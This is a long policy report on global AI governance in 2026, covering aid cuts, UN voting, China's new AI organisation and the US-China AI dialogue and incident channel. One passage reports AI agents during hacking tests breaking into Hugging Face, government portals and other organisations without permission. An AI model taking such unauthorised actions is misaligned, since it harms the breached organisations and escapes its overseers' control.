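China supports worldwide rules in principle. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. On the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to coordinate so that AI stays under human control, but the Chinese account of their meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. China is also founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish. No Western countries have joined, and people at the Brookings workshop thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. They spoke anonymously and mostly from a Western perspective, so a Chinese official might judge it differently.

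The EU has gone furthest in adopting binding AI rules at home. Its AI Act requires tests for some systems, though in 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk uses by 16 months. In Geneva, its representative argued for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom. Yet the EU joined Pax Silica in June, as did Germany and the Netherlands. European governments evidently think they can work with Washington on chips while disagreeing with it about regulation.

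India wants wide access to AI and voluntary cooperation, and it avoids choosing between forums. It signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and wrote the Delhi text. During the Delhi summit it also signed a declaration with the United States that promised a global approach friendly to entrepreneurs. It was one of the countries behind the June statement on AI opportunity, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a further agreement in November. Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI* reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said safety and trust were at the centre of the Delhi declaration. But safety and trust make up one of its seven themes, and that theme contains no duties.

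Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because it was vague about governance and national security, but a year later it signed the Delhi declaration, which contains little on either. The British government may have lowered its expectations, and it may also have found it easier to sign once the United States had. Britain still publishes the scientific report that Bengio leads, which probably contributes more to safety than signing either document.

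### Lost substance or lost American support?

The talks have lost some substance, though they never produced binding rules. Governments dropped the shared warning about catastrophic harm and did not finish their plan to define thresholds. Scientists still raise both issues. Bengio's latest report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the UN panel's findings on control are at least as worrying as anything in the Bletchley text.

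The safety language did not return when the United States signed again in Delhi, which suggests that a lack of American support was not the only reason for its absence. American opposition may still have shaped the Delhi declaration, because hosts who want every signature have reason to remove whatever the most reluctant government dislikes. India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures.

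Other causes date from before Trump's return. China was missing from the testing group in 2023 and from the Seoul statements in 2024. The theme had also begun to change in Seoul, where ministers called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" and put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in the title of their statement. A different American president would probably have signed in Paris and might have kept the work on thresholds going, but China would still have been outside the testing group and many governments would still have been more interested in access.

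The timing provides little evidence that aid cuts caused the change. Trump froze American aid only three weeks before the Paris summit, too late for lost aid to have altered American views on AI. The same new administration made the decisions on both aid and AI, and it had campaigned on putting America first. Britain refused to sign in Paris two weeks before it announced its own aid cut, then signed in Delhi while the cut was going ahead.

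Funding cuts are more likely to harm the newest part of the system, the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without any new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing UN offices. Governments cut their core contributions to the UN by more than a quarter that year.

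## Do aid cuts weaken cooperation on AI?

There is no direct evidence that aid cuts have weakened cooperation on AI, and the indirect evidence suggests that any effect so far is small. Cuts could reduce the diplomatic support donors can draw on in AI talks, take away the money that lets poorer countries take part, or help China win over governments that Western donors have stopped helping. The case is strongest for poorer countries' participation, although most of them had little part in AI governance even before the cuts.

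### What the United States has bought with aid

The clearest evidence that the United States pays for diplomatic support comes from the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate among countries for two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares American aid to developing countries in the years they held a seat with aid to the same countries in other years, from 1946 to 2001. Aid was 59 per cent higher while a country sat on the council, or roughly $16 million more a year for a country receiving the average of about $26 million (in 1996 prices).

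The timing makes other explanations unlikely. Aid rose in the year a country won its Security Council seat and fell back to about its old level after the term ended. Members cannot serve two terms in a row, so their departure is not a sign that they have become less important. Aid also rose more when more was at stake. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the council. Aid to members rose by nearly 170 per cent in the third of years with the most coverage and hardly at all in the third with the least.

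These figures measure what the United States paid, but not how countries voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* adds records of council votes from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the American government rewards countries with its own aid when Americans like them, and through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, when Americans distrust them. If so, the United States could still buy votes through the IMF after cutting aid.

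The evidence is less consistent for the General Assembly, where every UN member votes. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2006) studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid moved recipients' votes towards the American position. The effect came mainly from money that went straight into a government's budget and from grants that the recipient could spend with any supplier. The economists had expected this, since a government has more reason to return a favour for money it controls. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors, which suggests that Britain has fewer such votes to lose by cutting aid.

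Earlier studies split almost evenly over whether aid affects UN votes. *Does U.S. Foreign Assistance Elicit Support for U.S. Policy*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found no significant relationship over five years of votes. But a simple comparison can miss a real effect because, according to *Aid for Vote*, the United States has given more aid since the Cold War to countries that oppose it at the UN. Aid could therefore be winning some votes even if recipients still side with the United States less often than other countries do.

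### Why cuts need not lose those votes

Evidence that donors pay for votes does not show that cutting aid loses votes. The Security Council payments were temporary and went to a few countries at a time, so a government that closes its health programmes can still find $16 million for a vote it badly wants. USAID also mostly ran projects, such as clinics and laboratory training, which Dreher and colleagues expected to win less support than money a recipient government can spend as it likes.

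A donor can also get its way by threatening to cut aid. Kuziemko and Werker note that Yemen lost American aid after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf War. More recently, dozens of governments accepted new conditions in the American health agreements while their funding was shrinking.

UN votes in 2025 provide an early test of whether aid cuts turn governments against the United States. The Guardian found that countries were voting less often with the United States and more often with China, and interpreted this as the world moving towards China. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026) disagreed after checking how each country voted on recurring resolutions. The United States changed its vote on 12 of them, more than in any earlier year, while 104 countries changed none and most of the rest changed one or two. If lost aid had turned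 many governments against the United States, more of them would probably have changed their votes.

This test covers only one year, and governments often vote from habit on resolutions they have seen many times. The United States also had little support to lose. The Heritage Foundation (2024) calculates that other countries have voted with it only about 35 per cent of the time on average since 1983.

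Others argue that the cuts will reduce US influence. *USAID Cuts Weaken U.S. Influence at the United Nations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument about the UN. The Quincy Institute's *How Funding Cuts to U.S. Global Health Initiatives Undermines American Interests* claims that health funding provides leverage in negotiations on security and trade. However, its evidence is about public opinion of the United States in recipient countries, and it does not examine any negotiation.

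### Aid and public opinion

American health aid seems to make people think better of the United States. Stanford FSI's *Foreign Health Aid Bolsters America's 'Soft Power'* describes a study of 258 surveys, covering more than 260,000 people in 45 low- and middle-income countries between 2002 and 2016. The share of people with a very favourable opinion of the United States was 19 percentage points higher in the places and years with the most health aid than in those with the least. Aid for governance, infrastructure, humanitarian relief and the military had no such association.

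Such a comparison cannot rule out that the United States gives more to countries that already like it. To address this, Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood (2014), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, used the severity of each country's HIV epidemic. A worse epidemic brings more American HIV money but should not otherwise make people fonder of the United States, so any extra goodwill in badly affected countries probably comes from the aid. They found that opinion of the United States improved substantially. Their Devpolicy Blog post, *Doing well by doing good* (2014), also cites a companion paper showing that favourable opinion abroad can bring foreign policy benefits.

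There is less evidence on what happens when aid is cut. Pew Research Center's *What do people in middle-income countries think about cuts* (2026) surveyed 20,888 adults in 16 countries that had each lost more than 75 per cent of their American aid since 2024. In Ghana, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, at least four in ten people expected the cuts to harm their country, at least twice the share who expected them to help. Peruvians were evenly split, and in Nigeria 35 per cent expected harm and 30 per cent expected benefit. Many people elsewhere were unsure. People who don't know whether the cuts will affect their country are unlikely to press their government to punish the United States for them.

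*Did USAID Aid the US* (2026), a student thesis at the University of Chicago, tests the 2025 cuts more directly. It tracked the tone of newspapers in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that a country's tone score fell by 0.05 for every 1 per cent of its GDP lost in aid. That is a small change if the scores follow the source database's usual range of roughly −10 to +10. In countries that already had a low opinion of the United States, the tone improved as more aid was lost. The thesis concludes that the cuts will weaken American influence, but its results suggest that this depends heavily on the country.

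None of these studies examines AI. Lost goodwill would weaken cooperation on AI only if governments let it influence their positions on a subject that few of their voters follow. India is a useful case because it is a large developing country that is important for AI. It lost more than three-quarters of its American aid, yet in 2026 it signed a declaration on AI with the United States and joined the American-backed statement on AI opportunity. India wants access to chips, models and investment, which the United States can still offer. For countries that want the same things, aid may matter little in AI negotiations.

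### Paying for poorer countries to take part

To take part in AI governance, a country needs officials and researchers who understand AI systems well enough to argue about them. Aid pays for some of this expertise. The main British programme is AI for Development (AI4D), run jointly with Canada's International Development Research Centre. It began in Africa in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Sweden. Its second phase began in 2024 and also covers Asia. Britain is contributing £53 million of a £63.6 million partnership that lasts until March 2029, according to ICTworks, a website about technology in aid work.

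Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, says in *AI for Development* that the programme of that name (AI4D) pays for African research on AI risks and regulation, postgraduate training and better datasets. Its clearest contribution to policy is in Ghana, where the FCDO reports that the head of an AI laboratory supported by the programme contributed to the national AI strategy. AI4D also says that its researchers took part in discussions of AI governance in Geneva in 2026. Both accounts come from the programme or its funder, and neither shows that a government changed its position.

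Britain does not appear to have cut AI4D. In October 2025, eight months after the government announced its aid cut, fundsforNGOs (2025) reported that the University of Cape Town would host the programme's twelfth laboratory, which will study AI safety and security risks in African settings. The government also announced a £2.75 million project to find out which AI tools help people in Africa. AI work has fared better under the cuts than most British aid, possibly because it also suits the government's interest in technology.

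The budget is still small. ICTworks points out that the FCDO's spending plans mention digital development on only one line, with £24 million in 2026-27, £22 million the next year and £24 million the year after. The 2026-27 amount is about a third of one per cent of the ministry's programme aid that year. Other cuts could also affect this work, because the head of the Ghanaian laboratory receives separate money from the FCDO's office in Ghana, and Britain is shrinking its country budgets outside conflict zones.

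AI4D's description of its second phase lists Sweden and USAID as additional funders. Sweden increased its total aid in 2025. USAID closed that July, so its contribution probably ended then, but there is no public figure for how much it gave.

Companies and foundations may replace some donors. Canada's IDRC reports that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is helping to pay for the project on useful AI tools, and the Ghanaian laboratory has also worked with Google. Corporate money is better than none, but if it became the main source, poorer countries would learn how to regulate AI from people funded by the companies those countries may need to regulate.

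Much of the worldwide effort on AI, including the UN's Global Dialogue, had no dedicated funding to lose. Camelli and de Mooij proposed a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme to give poorer countries access to computing power, shared datasets and training, but in January 2026 this was only one idea for the Dialogue's agenda. A programme the size of AI4D cannot change how unevenly computing power is distributed. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN estimate that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, while American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

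Aid cuts do not seem to be the main reason countries are excluded from AI governance. In 2024, before the American aid freeze, 118 countries were already outside the main international AI initiatives, which governments had set up among small groups of mostly rich countries. More aid might have prepared other countries to take part, but it would not have got them invited.

### China's offer

China is offering developing countries a place in AI governance while Western donors withdraw. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the World AI Cooperation Organization as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The first members signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry describes an independent intergovernmental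 body that will promote cooperation and global governance, but does not mention funding.

China announced two action plans at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, one on AI cooperation and development and one on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). CGTN's *World AI Conference* reports that Fudan University started a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South. This could build lasting contacts, as Western scholarships have done. China shows less sign of replacing Western money in health, since it gives WHO little beyond its dues.

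It is unclear whether countries joined the World AI Cooperation Organization because they had lost aid. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states. Several of these countries had disputes with the United States long before 2025, and Brazil had received little American aid. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Togo, Sudan and Tanzania. That brought the number of African members to 13, about a quarter of the countries on the continent most exposed to the cuts.

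Some of the signatories lost a lot of aid. American aid to Pakistan fell by 96 per cent between 2024 and 2026, aid to Indonesia fell by more than 75 per cent, and Britain is reducing its aid to Tanzania to £5 million a year. But Pakistan has been close to China for decades, and a country can join the new organisation without leaving any other. A fair test would compare countries that depended equally on Western aid but lost different amounts, to see whether those that lost more were more likely to sign.

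The evidence on how much influence China gains from aid is also mixed. The Watson Institute's *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022) summarises research finding that Chinese aid to Africa does not increase support for China among the people who benefit, and may reduce it, while American aid appears to raise support for the United States. Governments may respond differently from their citizens. Abudula's master's thesis, *Chinese Foreign Aid and the UNGA Voting Patterns of the Recipients* (2018), covers 120 countries between 2000 and 2014. It found that recipients of Chinese grants voted with China more often in the UN General Assembly, but that other forms of Chinese aid had no such effect. An earlier article on Good Authority found evidence that China rewards recipients who support its foreign policy, so some of the grants may have been rewards for earlier votes.

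### Do countries that cannot build frontier AI matter?

The strongest objection to this claim is that few aid recipients build frontier AI, so even if cuts did drive recipients away, it might matter little for the most dangerous systems. Critics of this objection argue, some more convincingly than others, that poorer countries matter in other ways.

The chip supply chain gives little reason to think that aid cuts weaken cooperation on AI, because advanced chips and chipmaking machines are made mostly in rich places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which do not rely on aid.

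Lost data is a better argument that aid cuts weaken cooperation on AI, though it affects how useful AI is more than how safe it is. Developers need health records and data in local languages to build systems that work in poorer countries, and to notice when they don't. The Quincy Institute reports that the Demographic and Health Surveys, which collected data on child mortality, nutrition and disease in more than 90 countries, stopped operating because of the American cuts. That hurts anyone building or testing medical AI for those countries, but it does not make an agreement between governments harder to reach.

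Poorer countries also vote on technical standards. Each national member of the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes standards for AI management and risk, has one vote. Countries without their own experts tend to stay away or follow a larger partner. If aid no longer trains such experts, China and the United States will find it easier to gather votes for rival standards.

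Incident reporting is the part of AI cooperation whose link to aid looks most like that of disease surveillance. Somebody has to notice that an AI system has caused harm and tell a regulator or developer who can act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse itself, wherever the user is. Nobody can do that for a model that anyone can download, so regulators depend on reports from the places where people use it. A country with no trained staff may miss a fraud or failure that is about to appear elsewhere. The Cape Town laboratory could help with this, and it costs far less than a network of disease laboratories. But few countries of any income level have a working system for reporting AI incidents, so the cuts can do little damage here yet.

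Camelli and de Mooij argue on grounds of legitimacy that if only small groups of countries or the market set the rules, the rules will reflect the power of the few who build AI. The UN can bring everyone into one forum, even if smaller bodies move faster on technical standards. Such a forum would not stop a dangerous system in California or Shenzhen, but it would matter more if developers began moving their data centres to countries with cheap power and few rules. A government that had no part in writing an agreement would have less reason to enforce it, and one without technical staff might not know what was happening in its own data centres.

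## Can the United States and China manage AI risks together?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has promised to limit what its companies build. This is still progress, since China did not join the testing group at Bletchley or the safety statements in Seoul. But restraint would require each government to trust that the other was also holding back, and neither can verify this. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI, so an agreement between the two governments could reduce much of the danger even if no other country joined.

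### What the two governments agreed in September

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. Both governments say they have set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and will create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They differ mainly over names and what the talks might lead to.

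| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Worldwide rules | The talks must not lead to them | The UN should have a central role |

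Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his new name for AI. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The name could matter if officials had to decide whether to use a channel for "super intelligence" to discuss an accident with an ordinary AI system.

The disagreement about worldwide rules is more serious. The American government wants the talks to stay between the two countries. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the same dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and said the UN should be central to governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue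 'important pathway' for global governance*).

The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and held the first session during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. The officials handling AI therefore already meet often and report to their leaders, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

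In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also said that they could discuss AI agents that nobody can control, and how to stop non-state groups from acquiring cyber and biological weapons. The ministers in Seoul named similar dangers in the 2024 statement that China did not sign.

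### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If his account is accurate, this is the most specific limit on AI that the two leaders have accepted together.

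The public evidence for it comes mostly from Bessent's statements. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi calls on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" but does not mention armed forces. The United States had not published its account of the meeting when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared on 20 November.

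Bessent also described the limit in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". A small drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which had happened.

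Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, but they are more likely to automate them if they expect the other side to do it first. A public commitment by both leaders might ease that fear even if neither side could verify it, though it would be more reassuring if both had published the same text.

### What was working by early December

In mid-November, the two governments had promised an incident channel but still had to settle most of its details. Neither had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it is unclear which events would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"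 dialogue amid AI tensions*). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were due to settle the details within days.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the Trump–Xi meeting itself, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but press reports of the meeting mention no separate session or exchange of testing methods.

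This slow start does not prove that the plan has failed. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). At the same pace, the AI channel would start work around March 2027.

The military channels, by contrast, are working. The two armed forces' group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). The maritime talks rest on a 1998 agreement, and their history suggests that political tension could also interrupt talks on AI. They stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until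 April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two sides went 20 months without the meetings meant to prevent a collision at sea, while tension over Taiwan made one more dangerous.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of the largest economies in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress there will probably come from the two leaders' own meeting.

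### Did the summer's incidents lead to the channel?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into systems they had no permission to enter. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. According to Veja, OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites.

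These incidents are a good reason to have a channel. An AI agent breaking into a government network looks much like a foreign spy agency doing so. If American agents had entered a Chinese military network by accident, China could easily have taken it for an attack, and an early warning from the United States might have prevented retaliation.

The dialogue would probably have happened even without the attack on Hugging Face, since AI was already on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, two months earlier. Ten days after the visit, a commentary from Fudan University credited the leaders with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

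The summer's incidents may have had more to do with the alert channel. At the September trade talks, the United States proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent listed uncontrollable agents as a possible topic, but he gave a general reason for the dialogue, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the incidents made an alert system more urgent. If a record of the May talks showed that either side had already proposed a channel, that would mean it was coming without the incidents.

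### Why both sides may race when neither wants to

A simple model helps explain why two governments that prefer restraint may race anyway. Each chooses between restraint and racing. Each cell gives illustrative values for the outcome, first to the United States and then to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

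Both countries do best if both hold back. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 for holding back too and 3 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for holding back and 2 for racing. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. The average payoff is then 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A government that thinks the odds are even will race, and if its rival reasons the same way, both will get 2 instead of 4.

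The more a government fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. If holding back alone were worth −4 instead of 0, each side would have to be about 86 per cent sure that the other would hold back too. According to Chatham House, each side sees losing the competition as a threat to its existence and hopes that winning would bring an advantage its rivals could not match.

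Ambition can be a bigger obstacle than fear. Suppose racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would dominate the next century. Racing would then be better whatever the other side did, even if it were certain to hold back. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, which suggests that he may see it this way.

Restraint is still possible in the second case if each side can detect a breach and respond, as the United States and Canada can with pollution in the Great Lakes. A country that secretly raced would gain one point for every year its rival failed to notice and lose two for every year of open racing afterwards. Cheating would benefit the country only if it stayed secret for a long time or if the head start won the race outright, and both are plausible with AI.

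Restraint therefore depends on verification, and Chatham House thinks neither government will accept it at present. In its view, China cannot let outsiders examine its confidential training processes or its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The United States has no reason to bind its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and it would rather not regulate them at all. The model also leaves out competition within each country. A president who wanted restraint would still have to impose it on companies racing one another.

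### What a hotline can and cannot do

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not reveal what the other side is building. In the model, it makes accidents less harmful without directly raising p. If it improved all four outcomes equally, the level of trust needed for restraint would stay at two-thirds. But racing causes more accidents, so a hotline might help most when both sides race, which could make racing slightly more attractive. If it raised each side's payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 2.5, the required level of trust would rise to about 71 per cent. This is a poor reason to do without a hotline, because the two countries are already racing and a misread accident could start a war.

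The channel also depends on the country at fault choosing to use it. A government that reports an accident admits that its technology failed and may reveal what the technology can do. China's handling of SARS shows that a government can delay reporting even when its scientists know what is happening. Officials may also not know about an accident because the company responsible has not told them. The channel would be reliable only if companies had a duty to report serious incidents to their own government.

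Sharing methods for testing models could do more to build trust, because each side would learn how carefully the other checks its systems. Either side could still share a good method and then ignore the results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes badly wrong. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but thought that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. This is a reasonable hope, since officials who know each other are more likely to believe a warning.

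### Chips

The United States also limits the chips that China can use, which doesn't require trust. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. Its new rule restricts Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, is therefore responsible for both restricting China's access to chips and leading the dialogue with China on AI safety.

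Supporters see no contradiction. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks. A country with a comfortable lead can also spend more time on testing. Export controls do not require Chinese cooperation, and they reduce what China can gain by racing.

However, the controls may make an agreement on restraint harder to reach. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it behind. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which other governments would find harder to count than chips from foreign suppliers. This may already be happening. The best chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, but Bessent says orders have been scarce because China is developing its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is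 right, the controls are gaining time but will make China's progress somewhat harder to monitor later.

So far the new rule has not stopped the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, warned that the summit would not change the American decision to compete with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls in the new Congress, which meets in January. In Putnam's terms, the set of deals that the United States could accept at home may be shrinking just as the dialogue begins.

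### Does durable governance need a crisis?

Chatham House argues that a lasting system for governing AI may emerge "only in response to a crisis", when inaction is clearly worse for leaders than coordination. Its first reason is great-power rivalry. It also argues that international bodies cannot enforce rules and that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is. It adds that governments know much less than the companies they would regulate. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

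Aid cuts are a minor part of this argument. Chatham House treats the American cuts as a sign of a wider retreat from cooperation and adds that spending cuts leave the UN with less technical capacity. It does not blame these cuts for the deadlock between the United States and China.

The agreements of 2026 do not refute the argument, because a dialogue and an unfinished hotline are not a durable system of governance. The summer's incidents are a better test. They made an alert system more urgent, yet in November Trump still opposed any worldwide regulation. A defender of the argument could reply that the incidents were too small to count as a crisis, but if the same is said of every incident that fails to produce rules, no evidence could prove the argument wrong.

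A crisis can give governments a reason to cooperate, but it can also damage the trust they need to do so. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than anything AI has caused, yet distrust from the pandemic still holds up the treaty that followed it.

An AI crisis might be especially divisive. If a system from the United States or China caused it, the other country would have reason to doubt its rival's safety claims. A disaster that showed how powerful AI had become could also persuade both governments that they could not risk falling behind.

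The two governments will be better able to use any opportunity a crisis creates if they have already agreed on what counts as an incident, who answers the call and what each side must disclose. These agreements don't require inspections or a treaty.

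## Can smaller groups of countries replace worldwide agreements?

Smaller groups of countries can replace worldwide agreements for some tasks, such as vaccine research and technical standards, but not for tasks where one outsider can undo the group's work. A group cannot fully protect itself from an unnoticed outbreak outside it, or from a dangerous AI system that an outsider builds. In health, the group would also have to replace the lost aid, and most of the likely members have been cutting theirs.

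### Several agreements instead of one

The best-known defence of fragmentation comes from research on climate change. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that governments manage climate policy through a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of agreements and bodies with no authority over one another, rather than a single set of agreed rules. The complex includes the UN climate convention, World Bank funds, G20 promises and deals between pairs of countries. Studies cited in the 2010 draft of the article found that the Montreal Protocol on ozone, another part of the complex, had done much more to limit warming gases than the UN convention's Kyoto Protocol.

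Keohane and Victor concede that a single treaty would probably be better if it were effective, adaptable and widely accepted. But governments with very different interests are unlikely to agree on such a treaty, and a weak one can block the alternatives. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries with Kyoto emission limits so that it could trade carbon credits, but the treaty's procedures kept it out. A World Bank fund to reduce deforestation moved ahead while UN talks on the subject stalled.

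A regime complex is most likely to work better than a treaty countries could realistically agree on when their interests differ widely, nobody yet knows which policies work, and conditions change quickly. Countries can join the parts they accept and revise one part without reopening the rest. In a lecture on the same subject, Keohane (2010) made a more modest case, advising governments to "make the best of a bad situation".

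The argument has conditions. Keohane and Victor propose six tests for a regime complex:

- Coherence: do its parts support one another or get in each other's way?
- Accountability: can governments and the public judge the participants and penalise failure?
- Effectiveness: are the rules good ones, and do members mostly follow them?
- Determinacy: are the rules clear enough for people to plan around?
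- Sustainability: would the arrangements survive a political shock?
- Epistemic quality: do the rules match the science, and can members correct them?

They rated the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 poorly on all six. The arrangements for sharing pathogens would do badly on coherence, because the American health agreements may give companies less reason to join the WHO system. A government can therefore accept that several agreements are better than a weak treaty and still object to the particular agreements in place.

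### The case for accepting fragmented AI rules

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a world body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, report that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. They think a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, suits AI better because governments need to share scientific knowledge, set standards, spread the benefits and prevent dangerous uses all at once, and each task needs different members. Governments can also start without a treaty, which could take years to negotiate and ratify.

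Klein and Patrick also warn of gaps, duplicated work and governments that choose whichever forum suits them best or set up a rival one. They expect such rivalry to be particularly common between the United States and China, and they cite cyberspace, where great powers split the rules, as a warning. Two years later, China has founded its own AI organisation and the United States leads a separate group on the supply chain.

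*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further. It argues that the EU, China, American states and dozens of other governments are already writing incompatible rules, and that companies should learn to work with them. People will feel AI's effects mainly where organisations use it, for example when a bank decides on a loan or a hospital makes a diagnosis.

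The CFR article's argument is persuasive for harms that stay in one place. If a lender in Kenya uses a biased model, Kenyan borrowers suffer and Kenya can regulate the lender, whatever the rules are in Brazil. Different rules still put small companies at a disadvantage, because they cannot afford lawyers in fifty countries as large companies can. But the article covers only the adoption of AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres, so it gives little reassurance about frontier systems whose failures could cross borders.

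### Do regional bodies already agree about AI?

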